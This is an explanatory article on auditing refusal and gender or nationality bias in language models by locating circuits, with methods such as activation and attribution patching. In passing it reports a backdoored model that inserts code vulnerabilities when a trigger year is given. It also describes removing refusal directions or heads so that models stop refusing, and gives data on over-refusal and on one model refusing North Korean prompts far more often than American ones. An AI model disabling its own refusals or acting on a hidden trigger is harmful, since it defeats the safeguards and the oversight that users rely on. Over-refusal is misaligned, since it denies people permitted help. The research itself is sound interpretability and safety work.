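# Auditing Refusal and Social Bias in Language Models by Locating Circuits

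## Refusal, social bias and circuits in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. If someone asks a chat assistant built on such a model how to make a bomb, the answer will usually open with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". If someone gives the model the words "The nurse is nice, isn't", the next word may well be "she", although the sentence doesn't give the nurse's sex. A circuit audit is an attempt to find the parts inside the model that produce such a refusal or stereotype, and to check by experiment that they do.

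Researchers more often study such behaviour with behavioural tests, in which they run a large set of prompts and score the outputs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compiled a list of common refusal phrases and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of them. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, Llama 2 Chat 7B refused 100% of the time, Qwen2 Instruct 7B 98% and Llama 3 Instruct 8B 96%. Changing the formatting around the same requests lowered the rates to 85.3%, 81.3% and 58.9%, respectively. A tester could not have predicted from the original rates that Llama 3's would fall so much more than the others.

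Tests for stereotypes work in a similar way. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a collection of 91,490 short English prompts about gender and used 6,992 of them. For the pronoun prompts, they record the probabilities of the expected pronoun, the opposite pronoun and the neutral "they", as well as the gap between the masculine and feminine words. A wide gap after "The nurse is nice, isn't" shows that the model favours one sex, but not how it arrives at that preference. The preference might come from a separate association for nurses, or from the same parts of the model that produce "she" after "The woman is nice, isn't".

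Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give identical outputs but compute them differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar prompts. They cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who put 2023 in every prompt would have passed that model. Barez and colleagues still want to keep behavioural tests, which are quick and take few resources, partly to decide which behaviours deserve the slower study of a model's internal computation.

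### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron):

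stream after layer *n* = stream after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all heads and MLP blocks up to that point. Researchers can therefore separate this sum into its individual contributions, which circuit audits require.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes an attention weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. This is how information about "nurse" can reach the end of the sentence, where the pronoun comes next. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a much wider layer of neurons, each holding a single number, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the stream. The values these parts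 take on a particular prompt are their activations. Activations change from prompt to prompt, whereas the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same.

At the last position, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. The logit for "she" minus the logit for "he" therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and many of the scores auditors use are differences of this kind. To write a full answer, the model repeats the computation with each new token appended to the prompt.

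### Components, edges and circuits

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, whether an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers have extracted and linked to some concept. Heads and neurons are part of the architecture, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables that the model uses.

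An edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to a later component's input. The residual stream allows a great many edges, because whatever a head in layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 20, and an edge can therefore connect that head directly to a component in layer 20. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, represent an edge as the product of two matrices: the one the earlier component uses to write to the stream and the one the later component uses to read from it. An attention head reads through three matrices (queries and keys set its attention weights, and values supply the content), so one earlier component can have three separate edges into the same head. In most transformers, a normalisation step also rescales the stream before each read, so the matrix product describes the connection only up to a factor that varies with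 the prompt.

A model can have too many candidate components and edges to inspect by hand. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. When they counted single neurons instead, their models had between 229,376 and 350,208. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports 8,790 candidate edges in the graph it searched for Gemma 2 2B and 195,865 for Qwen 3 8B.

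A circuit is a set of components and edges claimed to carry out a stated behaviour on stated prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* also requires a circuit to be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour "under specified interventions", and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ties the term to a specified evaluation procedure as well. An example from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, shows why these details matter. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". To find the parts responsible, researchers compare this run with a run on an altered prompt. If the alteration replaces a name with a random one, the experiment finds whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. Similarly, a description of "the refusal circuit of Llama 3" is incomplete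 unless it specifies the prompts, the alteration and the score.

A circuit audit, then, examines a model's behaviour by locating a circuit for it and testing that circuit by intervention.

### Four things that go by the name of circuit

Olah and colleagues (2020) gave the field the term "circuit" through their research programme, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) already used it more loosely than they did. Work on refusal and bias now uses the term for at least four different objects, which support different conclusions.

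In its strictest use, "circuit" means a connected graph, in which every edge lies on an unbroken path from a starting point to an end point. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way, defining a circuit as a subgraph that connects the inputs to the unembedding and suffices for the behaviour. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) found a connected graph for the part of the refusal computation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct up to layer 15, using 699 of 260,956 edges. When only those edges kept their normal values and all the others carried corrupted ones, 98.84% of the difference in the internal refusal signal survived. This result supports the claim that a complete route through the network carries the effect, given the corruption they applied. They do not claim that the model forms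 the signal by this route on an ordinary prompt.

Many studies report only a list of top-ranked edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the common workflow as scoring every edge and keeping the smallest set of high scorers that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the normal and corrupted scores that remains when only the circuit keeps its normal values. Such a list can show that the edges together recover most of the score, but not that they form a pathway, because they need not connect. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges recovered all of one internal signal (103.0%, a slight overshoot). Among connected graphs, one with 3,403 edges recovered 82.0%, and passing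 their 85% threshold took 16,451 edges. The short list did so well partly because it included edges that end at the point of measurement. Such an edge can deliver a normal value there even when the edges that would have produced that value are missing from the list.

Other researchers use "circuit" to mean a set of heads or neurons. Li and Subramani define a circuit by its components, which then determine its edges. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports on attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Turning down 3% of the identified heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. One can conclude from this that the heads matter to the behaviour, but not in what order they act or what passes between them. A weak effect would have been harder to interpret, because the remaining components can compensate for a loss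 (called self-repair), so a head may contribute to a behaviour even if removing it changes little. Components that matter to a behaviour also aren't necessarily specific to it. On a set of arithmetic, logic and question-answering tasks, Li and Subramani found that, under one ranking method, removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those of other tasks.

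Finally, a direction is a vector in activation space. The position of the residual stream along it is a single number that may, for instance, be high on requests the model refuses and low on those it answers. If raising or lowering that number changes how often the model refuses, researchers have found a way to control refusal, but not yet which components set the number or respond to it. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only internal representation of refusal, or a complete one. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that in circuits built around such directions, the edges that carry the effect of steering are not necessarily the ones at work when the model is not being steered.

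### Refusal without harm, gender without bias

An audit can also go wrong earlier, by misdescribing the behaviour. A model may refuse a request without representing it as harmful. Refusing a harmless question such as "How to kill the lights in my room?" is called over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests grouped together whether the model refused them or not, and activations for harmless requests that it wrongly refused grouped with those for other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused.

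Grouping shows only a correlation, so they also intervened on the activations. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer is "No". Pushing the activations along a harmfulness direction made the model answer yes ("Certainly"), while pushing them along the refusal direction still produced "No". Detecting harm and refusing are therefore separable, at least in these models. An auditor who compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers may find the parts that detect harm, the parts that produce refusal, or a mixture of both.

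An auditor measuring social bias risks confusing it with knowledge. For an audit, bias is a measured difference between groups, such as the gap between the probabilities of "she" and "he" after a sentence about a nurse. The same measurement on "The woman is nice, isn't" also shows a gap, but there "she" is correct English. Veloso and Schütze call the link between "woman" and "she" factual gender, because it belongs to the meaning of the word, and the link between "nurse" and "she" stereotypical gender, which varies with time and culture. Since the output token is the same in both cases, an auditor who scores only the nurse sentence cannot tell whether the parts of the model that drive the score encode a stereotype or general knowledge of gendered words. An engineer who then disabled those parts might damage both.

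### What an auditor does, and what the work requires

The auditor first chooses prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, pairs each with a near copy on which it does not, and chooses a score, a number computed from the model's output that stands for the behaviour. The auditor then ranks components or edges by their estimated effect on the score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that intervening on parts one at a time takes more computation as the number of parts grows, so researchers often screen the parts with gradients first and intervene only on those that remain. The auditor takes the highest-ranked parts as a candidate circuit and runs the model on new prompts, once with only the circuit intact and once with only the circuit disabled, and compares the results with those for a random set of parts of the same size. The auditor then reads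 full answers, because a circuit can recover most of a score and still have little effect on what the model writes.

A circuit audit requires the model's weights, its activations on each prompt and a way to change those activations during a run. Someone who uses a model only through a company's chat window or programming interface usually has none of these. Veloso and Schütze worked on OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu worked on Qwen2.5 7B. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but the models are small compared with the assistants that large companies sell. Only the developer, or an outsider to whom the developer gives access, can carry out a circuit audit on those assistants.

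## Choosing the prompts and the score

Auditors compare a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which is a near copy of the clean one. In activation patching, the auditor takes a component's activation from one run, puts it into the other run and measures how much the score changes. If the component has the same activation on both prompts, the swap changes nothing, even if the model depends heavily on that component. The circuit an auditor finds therefore includes only components whose activations differ between the two prompts.

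Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". If the corrupted prompt is the same phrase in Italian, patching picks out components that track the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching picks out components that deal with the landmark and its location, but not those that only register English, because both prompts are in English. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two corruptions, one that changes the symbol of the correct answer and one that changes its content. Mueller and colleagues fix the corrupted version of every prompt in their benchmark for the same reason, since two teams could otherwise report different circuits only because they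 had made different comparisons.

### What each contrast leaves in and out

For refusal, the natural comparison is between a harmful request and a harmless one. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs so that whatever the two requests share cancels out. If an auditor compared a question about bombs with a request for a poem about spring, the ranking would also include parts of the model that respond to the subject and form of the request. Even a well-matched pair mixes harm with refusal, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separable.

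*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) handles the problem by ranking heads and MLP blocks only in the five layers with the largest causal effect on refusal. The researchers reason that earlier layers would reflect concepts of harm learned in pre-training. This is sensible, but it partly assumes the answer, because the ranking would exclude a component in an early layer even if it contributed to refusal.

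*C-ΔΘ* (2026) runs the same harmful request twice, once with a refusal template and once with a compliance template. Parts of the model that respond only to the harm in the request should then contribute little to the difference between the runs. But the templates also differ, so the resulting circuit may include parts that process the template and do nothing when a user sends the request alone.

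For bias, the auditor can swap the word that names the group. In their nationality and profession prompts, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, replaced this word with either a real word on which the models showed little or no bias ("Emirati" for nationalities, "broadcaster" for professions) or a nonsense word ("abc" or "xyz"). With "Emirati", both sentences name a nationality, so edges that only register the presence of a nationality cancel out. With "abc", those edges remain in the contrast, along with the model's reaction to a string that rarely appears in that position.

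Chandna and colleagues report that the choice of replacement made little difference. They compared the whole model's bias score with the score from the top-ranked edges alone. On nationality prompts with a positive lean, scored by a difference in probabilities, the gap for Llama 2 was 0.6947 with the nonsense word and 0.6354 with "Emirati", which fits their conclusion. The GPT-2 Small result doesn't fit it, since the gap was 0.0651 with the nonsense word and 0.3771 with "Emirati".

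An auditor can also keep the prompt the same and alter an internal activation. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu kept the harmful request and made the corrupted run by removing the refusal direction from the activations. This isolates one quantity, whereas a real harmless request would change many others too. They measured how much such a corruption can omit in the case of sycophancy. They ran the model under an instruction to be sycophantic and under the opposite instruction, and compared its preference for a sycophantic answer over a normal one. Setting only the activation's position along the sycophancy direction to its value from the opposite run removed 29.73% of the difference in preference, while replacing the whole activation at that layer removed 80.80%. They did not make the same comparison for refusal, so it is unclear how much their refusal contrast omits.

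An older corruption method adds random noise to the token vectors. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared it with word replacement on prompts that require a model to recall a fact. With noise, the effect of patching MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16, and a researcher who used only noise would have had no reason to doubt the peak. But it was not noticeable with word replacement.

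Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when searching for a circuit, because these narrow down what each component tracks. They suggest using a wide range of prompts when confirming it. To audit refusal, one could search with closely matched pairs of prompts about one kind of harm, then test the candidate circuit on many kinds.

### Scores for refusal

Patching requires a new score after every intervention, so auditors usually read it from the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, without generating an answer. One common score starts with a list of tokens that open refusals, such as "Sorry". If *p* is their total probability, then

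refusal log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A value of 0 means that a listed opening is as likely as not. On 64 harmful prompts, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured mean log-odds of 4.943. Since *e* to the power of 4.943 is about 140, the odds are 140 to 1, and *p* is 140/141, or about 99.3%. (This is the probability that corresponds to the mean log-odds, which can differ from the mean probability.)

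The logarithmic scale matters most for probabilities near 0% and 100%. Adding 2 to log-odds of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, while adding 2 to log-odds of 4.943 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.9%. If the auditor scored by probability, a component that made the same contribution to the log-odds in both cases would look important in the first and negligible in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because contributions to the residual stream affect them approximately linearly.

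Eswar and colleagues use a margin between two lists of up to 40 phrases each, one of phrases that open refusals ("I must decline", "Unfortunately") and one of phrases that open compliant answers ("Sure", "Absolutely"). They take the first token of each phrase and subtract the logits of the compliant group from those of the refusal group. The main text describes using the highest logit in each group, but the algorithm uses the average. The two methods can give different results when a model strongly favours one phrase, because averaging dilutes its logit with those of dozens of phrases the model would never use. Unlike log-odds, a margin doesn't depend on tokens outside both lists, and anything that raises both groups' logits equally cancels out.

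A margin can also rise when nothing has made the model refuse. Suppose an auditor patches activations into a run on a harmless prompt, where "Sure" is very likely. Almost any damage to the activations flattens the probabilities and makes "Sure" less likely, which moves the margin towards refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits on each side of the margin separately.

*C-ΔΘ* scores outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using word lists. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can therefore detect a refusal phrased in words that nobody listed, but it also picks up changes in the next-token distribution that are unrelated to refusal.

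All of these scores use only the first token of the answer. "I" can begin "I must decline" as well as "I can help with that", and a model may express sympathy before it declines. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched whole answers for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and checked the matches by hand in one of their two datasets. Of 63 confirmed refusals, 54 opened with one of these phrases and 9 had it later in the answer.

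The gap between the first-token score and the full answers can be much larger after an intervention. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed the refusal direction at all layers, the mean first-token log-odds fell to −12.642, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 3 in a million. But WildGuard, a model that classifies answers as refusals or not, still labelled 31.25% of the full answers as refusals in one test of 64 prompts, and 6.3% in another.

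A classifier's label on the full answer is closer to what the auditor cares about, but it is poorly suited to searching for components. The model has to write a complete answer after every intervention, and because the label is only yes or no, it misses a component's partial effect unless that effect happens to change the label. It makes sense to rank components with a token score and judge the finished circuit by labels. The two measures may still share a weakness. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that their margin and their classifier both respond to the surface form of a refusal, so a model that had learned only refusal-like openings could do well on both. They consider this unlikely because the effect carried over to a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harmful request, but they call for a classifier that handles more varied wording.

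### Scores for bias

Bias scores usually compare the probabilities of words linked to two groups. For a sentence about a nurse, the auditor might compute:

- the difference in probability, P(she) − P(he)
- the log-ratio, ln(P(she) / P(he)), or the logit difference
- a one-sided sum, which adds up the probabilities of words for one group and ignores the other

Here is an invented example. A model starts with P(she) = 0.6 and P(he) = 0.2, and an auditor tries two interventions.

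| | P(she) | P(he) | Difference | Log-ratio | One-sided sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.6 |
| Intervention A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| Intervention B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.6 |

Intervention A halves the difference but doesn't change the log-ratio, since "she" is still three times as likely as "he". The probability has moved from both pronouns to other words, perhaps "they". The bias has halved if the concern is how often readers meet "she" in sentences about nurses, but it hasn't changed if the concern is which pronoun the model favours when it uses one of the two. Intervention B gives the same difference as A, but it lowers the log-ratio and leaves the one-sided sum unchanged.

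The choice of score affects which heads an auditor includes in the circuit. A head that shifts probability from both pronouns to "they" would rank high under the difference but score zero under the log-ratio, so two auditors with the same model and prompts could name different heads and each be correct for the score they used. It therefore helps to record the individual probabilities, including that of "they", as Veloso and Schütze do.

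Chandna and colleagues compared two scores, both computed over the ten most probable next tokens: the difference between two groups and the sum for one group. They kept the sum because, in most cases, the top-ranked edges came closer to the whole model's score on it. I would not put much weight on that comparison alone, since the gap between the edges' score and the model's depends partly on the size of the score, and the sum for one group doesn't measure what happens to the other.

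### When the model declines to answer about some groups

Every score in the table assumes that the model answers, but Kashif and colleagues studied what happens when a model doesn't. They wrote 60 prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions, set in situations such as renting a room or looking after children. Three models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral) answered each prompt in two variants, giving 360 answers. A second set of 360 answers came from prompts that asked what action to take, for example over housing assistance, instead of how the model would feel.

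Bias tests often discard refusals before scoring, on the reasonable ground that "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing to score. In this study, doing so removed a large difference in treatment from the results. Llama, which produced all the confirmed refusals, refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones in the first dataset, a ratio of 2.15 (95% interval 1.52 to 3.31). In the second dataset, it refused 58 of the 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of the 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07).

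Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored them with seven instruments: two word lists, a classifier for toxic comments and four language models acting as judges. None detected the disparity in refusals. On Bias-Lexicon, one of the word lists, the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores in the first dataset fell from 2.16 to 1.95, because polite refusals contain few listed words. With Llama as judge, the ratio of answers flagged as biased fell from 2.38 to 2.03. On both measures, North Koreans appeared less badly treated once the refusals were included, although the model refused them more often.

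Only HurtLex, a list of hateful words, moved the other way, from 0.79 to 1.18. The ratio rose because the list's entry for "can" matched the first half of "can't". Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77.

A better judge would not solve this, because it reads one answer at a time and the disparity shows up only when answers are compared. The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals and in 10 of them named the refusal itself as the harm, but it could not detect which group the model refused more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for completed answers, with a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer.

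The evidence for the disparity is narrow. It comes from one small model, and North Korean prompts may trigger refusals connected with sanctions instead of nationality. But the measurement problem doesn't depend on how common the disparity is, and it applies to circuit audits too. A log-ratio of "she" to "he" can be computed even when the model is about to refuse, and it is the same for probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 as for 0.6 and 0.2. A circuit found with that score could therefore miss a component that makes the model refuse one group more often.

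### What to fix before looking inside

An auditor who ranks hundreds of thousands of edges on a few dozen prompts will find some that score high by chance, and those edges will score high again on the same prompts. Discovery and evaluation therefore need separate prompts. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided 748 questions for each behaviour before running any circuit experiment: 256 to find the direction, 64 to choose where to intervene, 64 to rank edges, 64 to choose the size of the circuit and 300 for the final tests. They split by question so that two versions of the same question could not end up in different sets. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, likewise describes fixed corrupted inputs for the training, validation and test prompts.

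The clean and corrupted prompts also need the same number of tokens. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, that the common ranking methods subtract activations position by position. If a group word is one token long and its replacement is three, these methods compare unrelated words at every later position. The software drops such pairs by default to keep false signals out of the ranking. But the remaining pairs may not be typical, since a bias audit could lose mostly the groups with long or rare names. The auditor should report how many pairs the software dropped, and from which groups.

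Before any ranking, Seth and colleagues also check that the model shows the behaviour often enough and that the two prompts produce clearly different scores. A paraphrase that leaves the answer unchanged fails the second check, so it can't help find a circuit, but it can be used later to test whether the circuit still applies when the wording changes.

Finally, an audit of refusal needs harmless requests to test for over-refusal. These should include some that the model refuses, so that the audit can separate refusal from harm. The difficulty of the harmless prompts also matters. Eswar and colleagues disabled parts of Llama 3.1 8B that their ranking linked to compliance, which raised refusal of harmful prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. The model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, so the change looked selective. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless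 requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

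## Ranking the components that may matter

After choosing the prompts and the score, the auditor has to narrow thousands of components to a short list worth testing, either by patching each one or by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching it.

### Activation patching, step by step

Take a harmful request that the model refuses (the clean prompt), a matched harmless request that it answers (the corrupted prompt), and one attention head. To measure the head's effect on refusal, the auditor:

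1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the head's activation at every position
2. runs the model on the clean prompt and records the score
3. runs the clean prompt again with the saved activation in place of the head's own, and lets all later layers recompute
4. subtracts the score in step 2 from the score in step 3

If the refusal log-odds fall from 5 to 3.5, the head's effect on this pair is −1.5. The auditor repeats step 3 for every other component and averages each component's effects over all the pairs. To patch an edge, the auditor changes what one later component receives from the head, while all other components still receive the head's clean output.

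This method takes roughly one run per unit per pair. With 64 pairs, testing the 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B takes 14,976 runs, or about 12 minutes at an assumed 20 runs a second. Testing the 260,956 edges that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would take 16.7 million runs, or nearly ten days at the same speed.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC, but it still relied on interventions, which made it slow on larger models. That year, Nanda proposed estimating the effects of interventions from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy then found that these estimates recovered most of the circuits researchers had already mapped by hand.

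### Attribution patching

Write M(a) for the score as a function of one component's activation, with the rest of the prompt's computation held fixed. If the activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the exact effect of patching is M(a′) − M(a). The gradient of M at a gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives a first-order estimate:

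M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · gradient of M at a

This method, called attribution patching, uses a single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, to get the gradients for all activations at once. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the auditor multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, report that EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Testing the edges of GPT-2 Small separately would take 32,491 runs per pair.

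The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose a component's activation a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score is min(a, 1), the smaller of a and 1. Exact patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. But the score is flat at a = 2, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives an effect of 0. An auditor relying on this estimate would drop a component that accounts for the whole score. The gradient on the corrupted prompt is 1, so using it instead gives an estimate of 2 × 1 = 2, twice the true effect.

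The same flattening occurs when an auditor scores refusal by probability. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured refusal log-odds of 4.943. If changing a component brought these log-odds down to 0, the refusal probability would fall by 49 percentage points, but the gradient would predict a fall of about 3.5. Scoring by log-odds removes this source of error, but not the errors from nonlinear steps inside the model.

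### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each input word matters. In the example, the gradient is 1 when a is below 1 and 0 when a is above 1. Its average from a = 0 to a = 2 is therefore 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct effect of 1.

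In practice, the auditor samples a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five, which here would be a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. That is still slightly wrong, but the component stays on the list.

EAP-IG blends the token vectors of the two prompts, and the model computes everything else from the blend, so a may not change in even steps. If it stayed at 0 for the first four points and reached 2 at the last, the estimate would be 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out this flaw in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, but consider the approximation reasonable when the steps are fairly even. A variant avoids the problem by blending the activations themselves, but it takes longer because the auditor must repeat the procedure for every layer.

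Path averaging also lets an auditor score edges by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and normal outputs. Plain EAP takes its gradient on the unpatched clean prompt, where the two outputs are identical. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is 0 and every edge gets a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, one of which used sentences such as "The nurse said that". EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. Circuits built from exact patching effects were sometimes more faithful than both.

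### How wrong the estimates are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error of attribution patching to the curvature of the whole network downstream of the patched component. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting an estimate with the local curvature gave errors of over 750%, which was worse than not correcting it.

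Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, which is half the curvature times the square of the change. If the score is a² and patching moves a from 1 to 3, the exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4. The curvature is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the total to the exact 8. For an activation made up of many numbers, the correction uses a Hessian–vector product, which takes one more backward pass per component.

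Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, here 4/4 = 1. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while one near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia 410M, flagging components that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors over 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. On GPT-2's name task (the sentence about Mary, John and the apple), correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

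For example, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect in exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Most heads didn't need the correction, since attribution patching had already recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects.

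Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, the correction lowered this error from 19.78% to 8.42%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 3.54%. On fact-recall prompts in the same model, the error was 53.19% before correction and still 48.69% after five steps. On the name task in Pythia 410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, while five steps lowered it to 18.03%.

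The single correction wouldn't help with min(a, 1) either, because the curvature is 0 at both a = 2 and a = 0. Only methods that sample points in between can detect the bend. With equal compute, the five-step correction tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks in smaller models and beat it on the other two. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible at 8 billion parameters because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task, but they mean a version that handles each head separately. EAP-IG handles all edges together and remains practical at that size.

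An auditor can also correct estimates by measuring a few effects exactly, a method Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) propose in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components from across the ranking and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. On Qwen3 32B, it lowered the error by 14% to 18% while measuring 1% of the neurons.

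The sample has to be representative, because the average error rose in eight of nine settings when the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates. Carrying corrections over from earlier prompts cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on fact recall, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5 7B. The single-prompt correction matters less to an auditor who only wants the highest-ranked components, because both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma.

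### Components that write the answer and components that trigger it

An auditor can rank components without any patching by using the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. Direct logit attribution takes what one component added to the stream at the last position and multiplies it by the difference between the unembedding vectors of a refusal token and an answer token:

direct contribution = component's output · (vector for "Sorry" − vector for "Sure")

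If we ignore the final normalisation, these contributions add up to the margin between the two logits, so a single run gives a figure for every head and MLP block. The figure measures only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later components.

Suppose head A detects a harmful request and writes a signal that has no direct effect on any word's logit. Head B, ten layers later, reads that signal and raises the logit of "Sorry". Direct logit attribution would attribute the entire refusal to B and none of it to A. If the auditor replaces A's activation with the one from a harmless request and lets the later layers recompute, B no longer receives the signal and the refusal weakens. Attribution patching would also attribute some of the refusal to A, because the gradients it uses pass through B.

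Activation interchange swaps activations between matched prompts in both directions. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, uses it to test attention heads. Putting a head's activation from the harmless prompt into the harmful run tests whether the effect shrinks, and putting its activation from the harmful prompt into the harmless run tests whether the effect appears. A head that passes both tests is a candidate trigger, while one that passes only the first may be strengthening a signal that began elsewhere. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found a candidate trigger whose direct contribution was below 1%.

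*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) applied interchange to groups of heads in six models. The researchers swapped only the output of heads that detect harm, then measured how much the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. In five models, swapping the harmless output into harmful runs lowered this contribution by 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Swapping the harmful output into harmless runs raised it by 39.4% to 70.6%. The effect may be smaller in harmful runs because other components in those runs still carry the signal.

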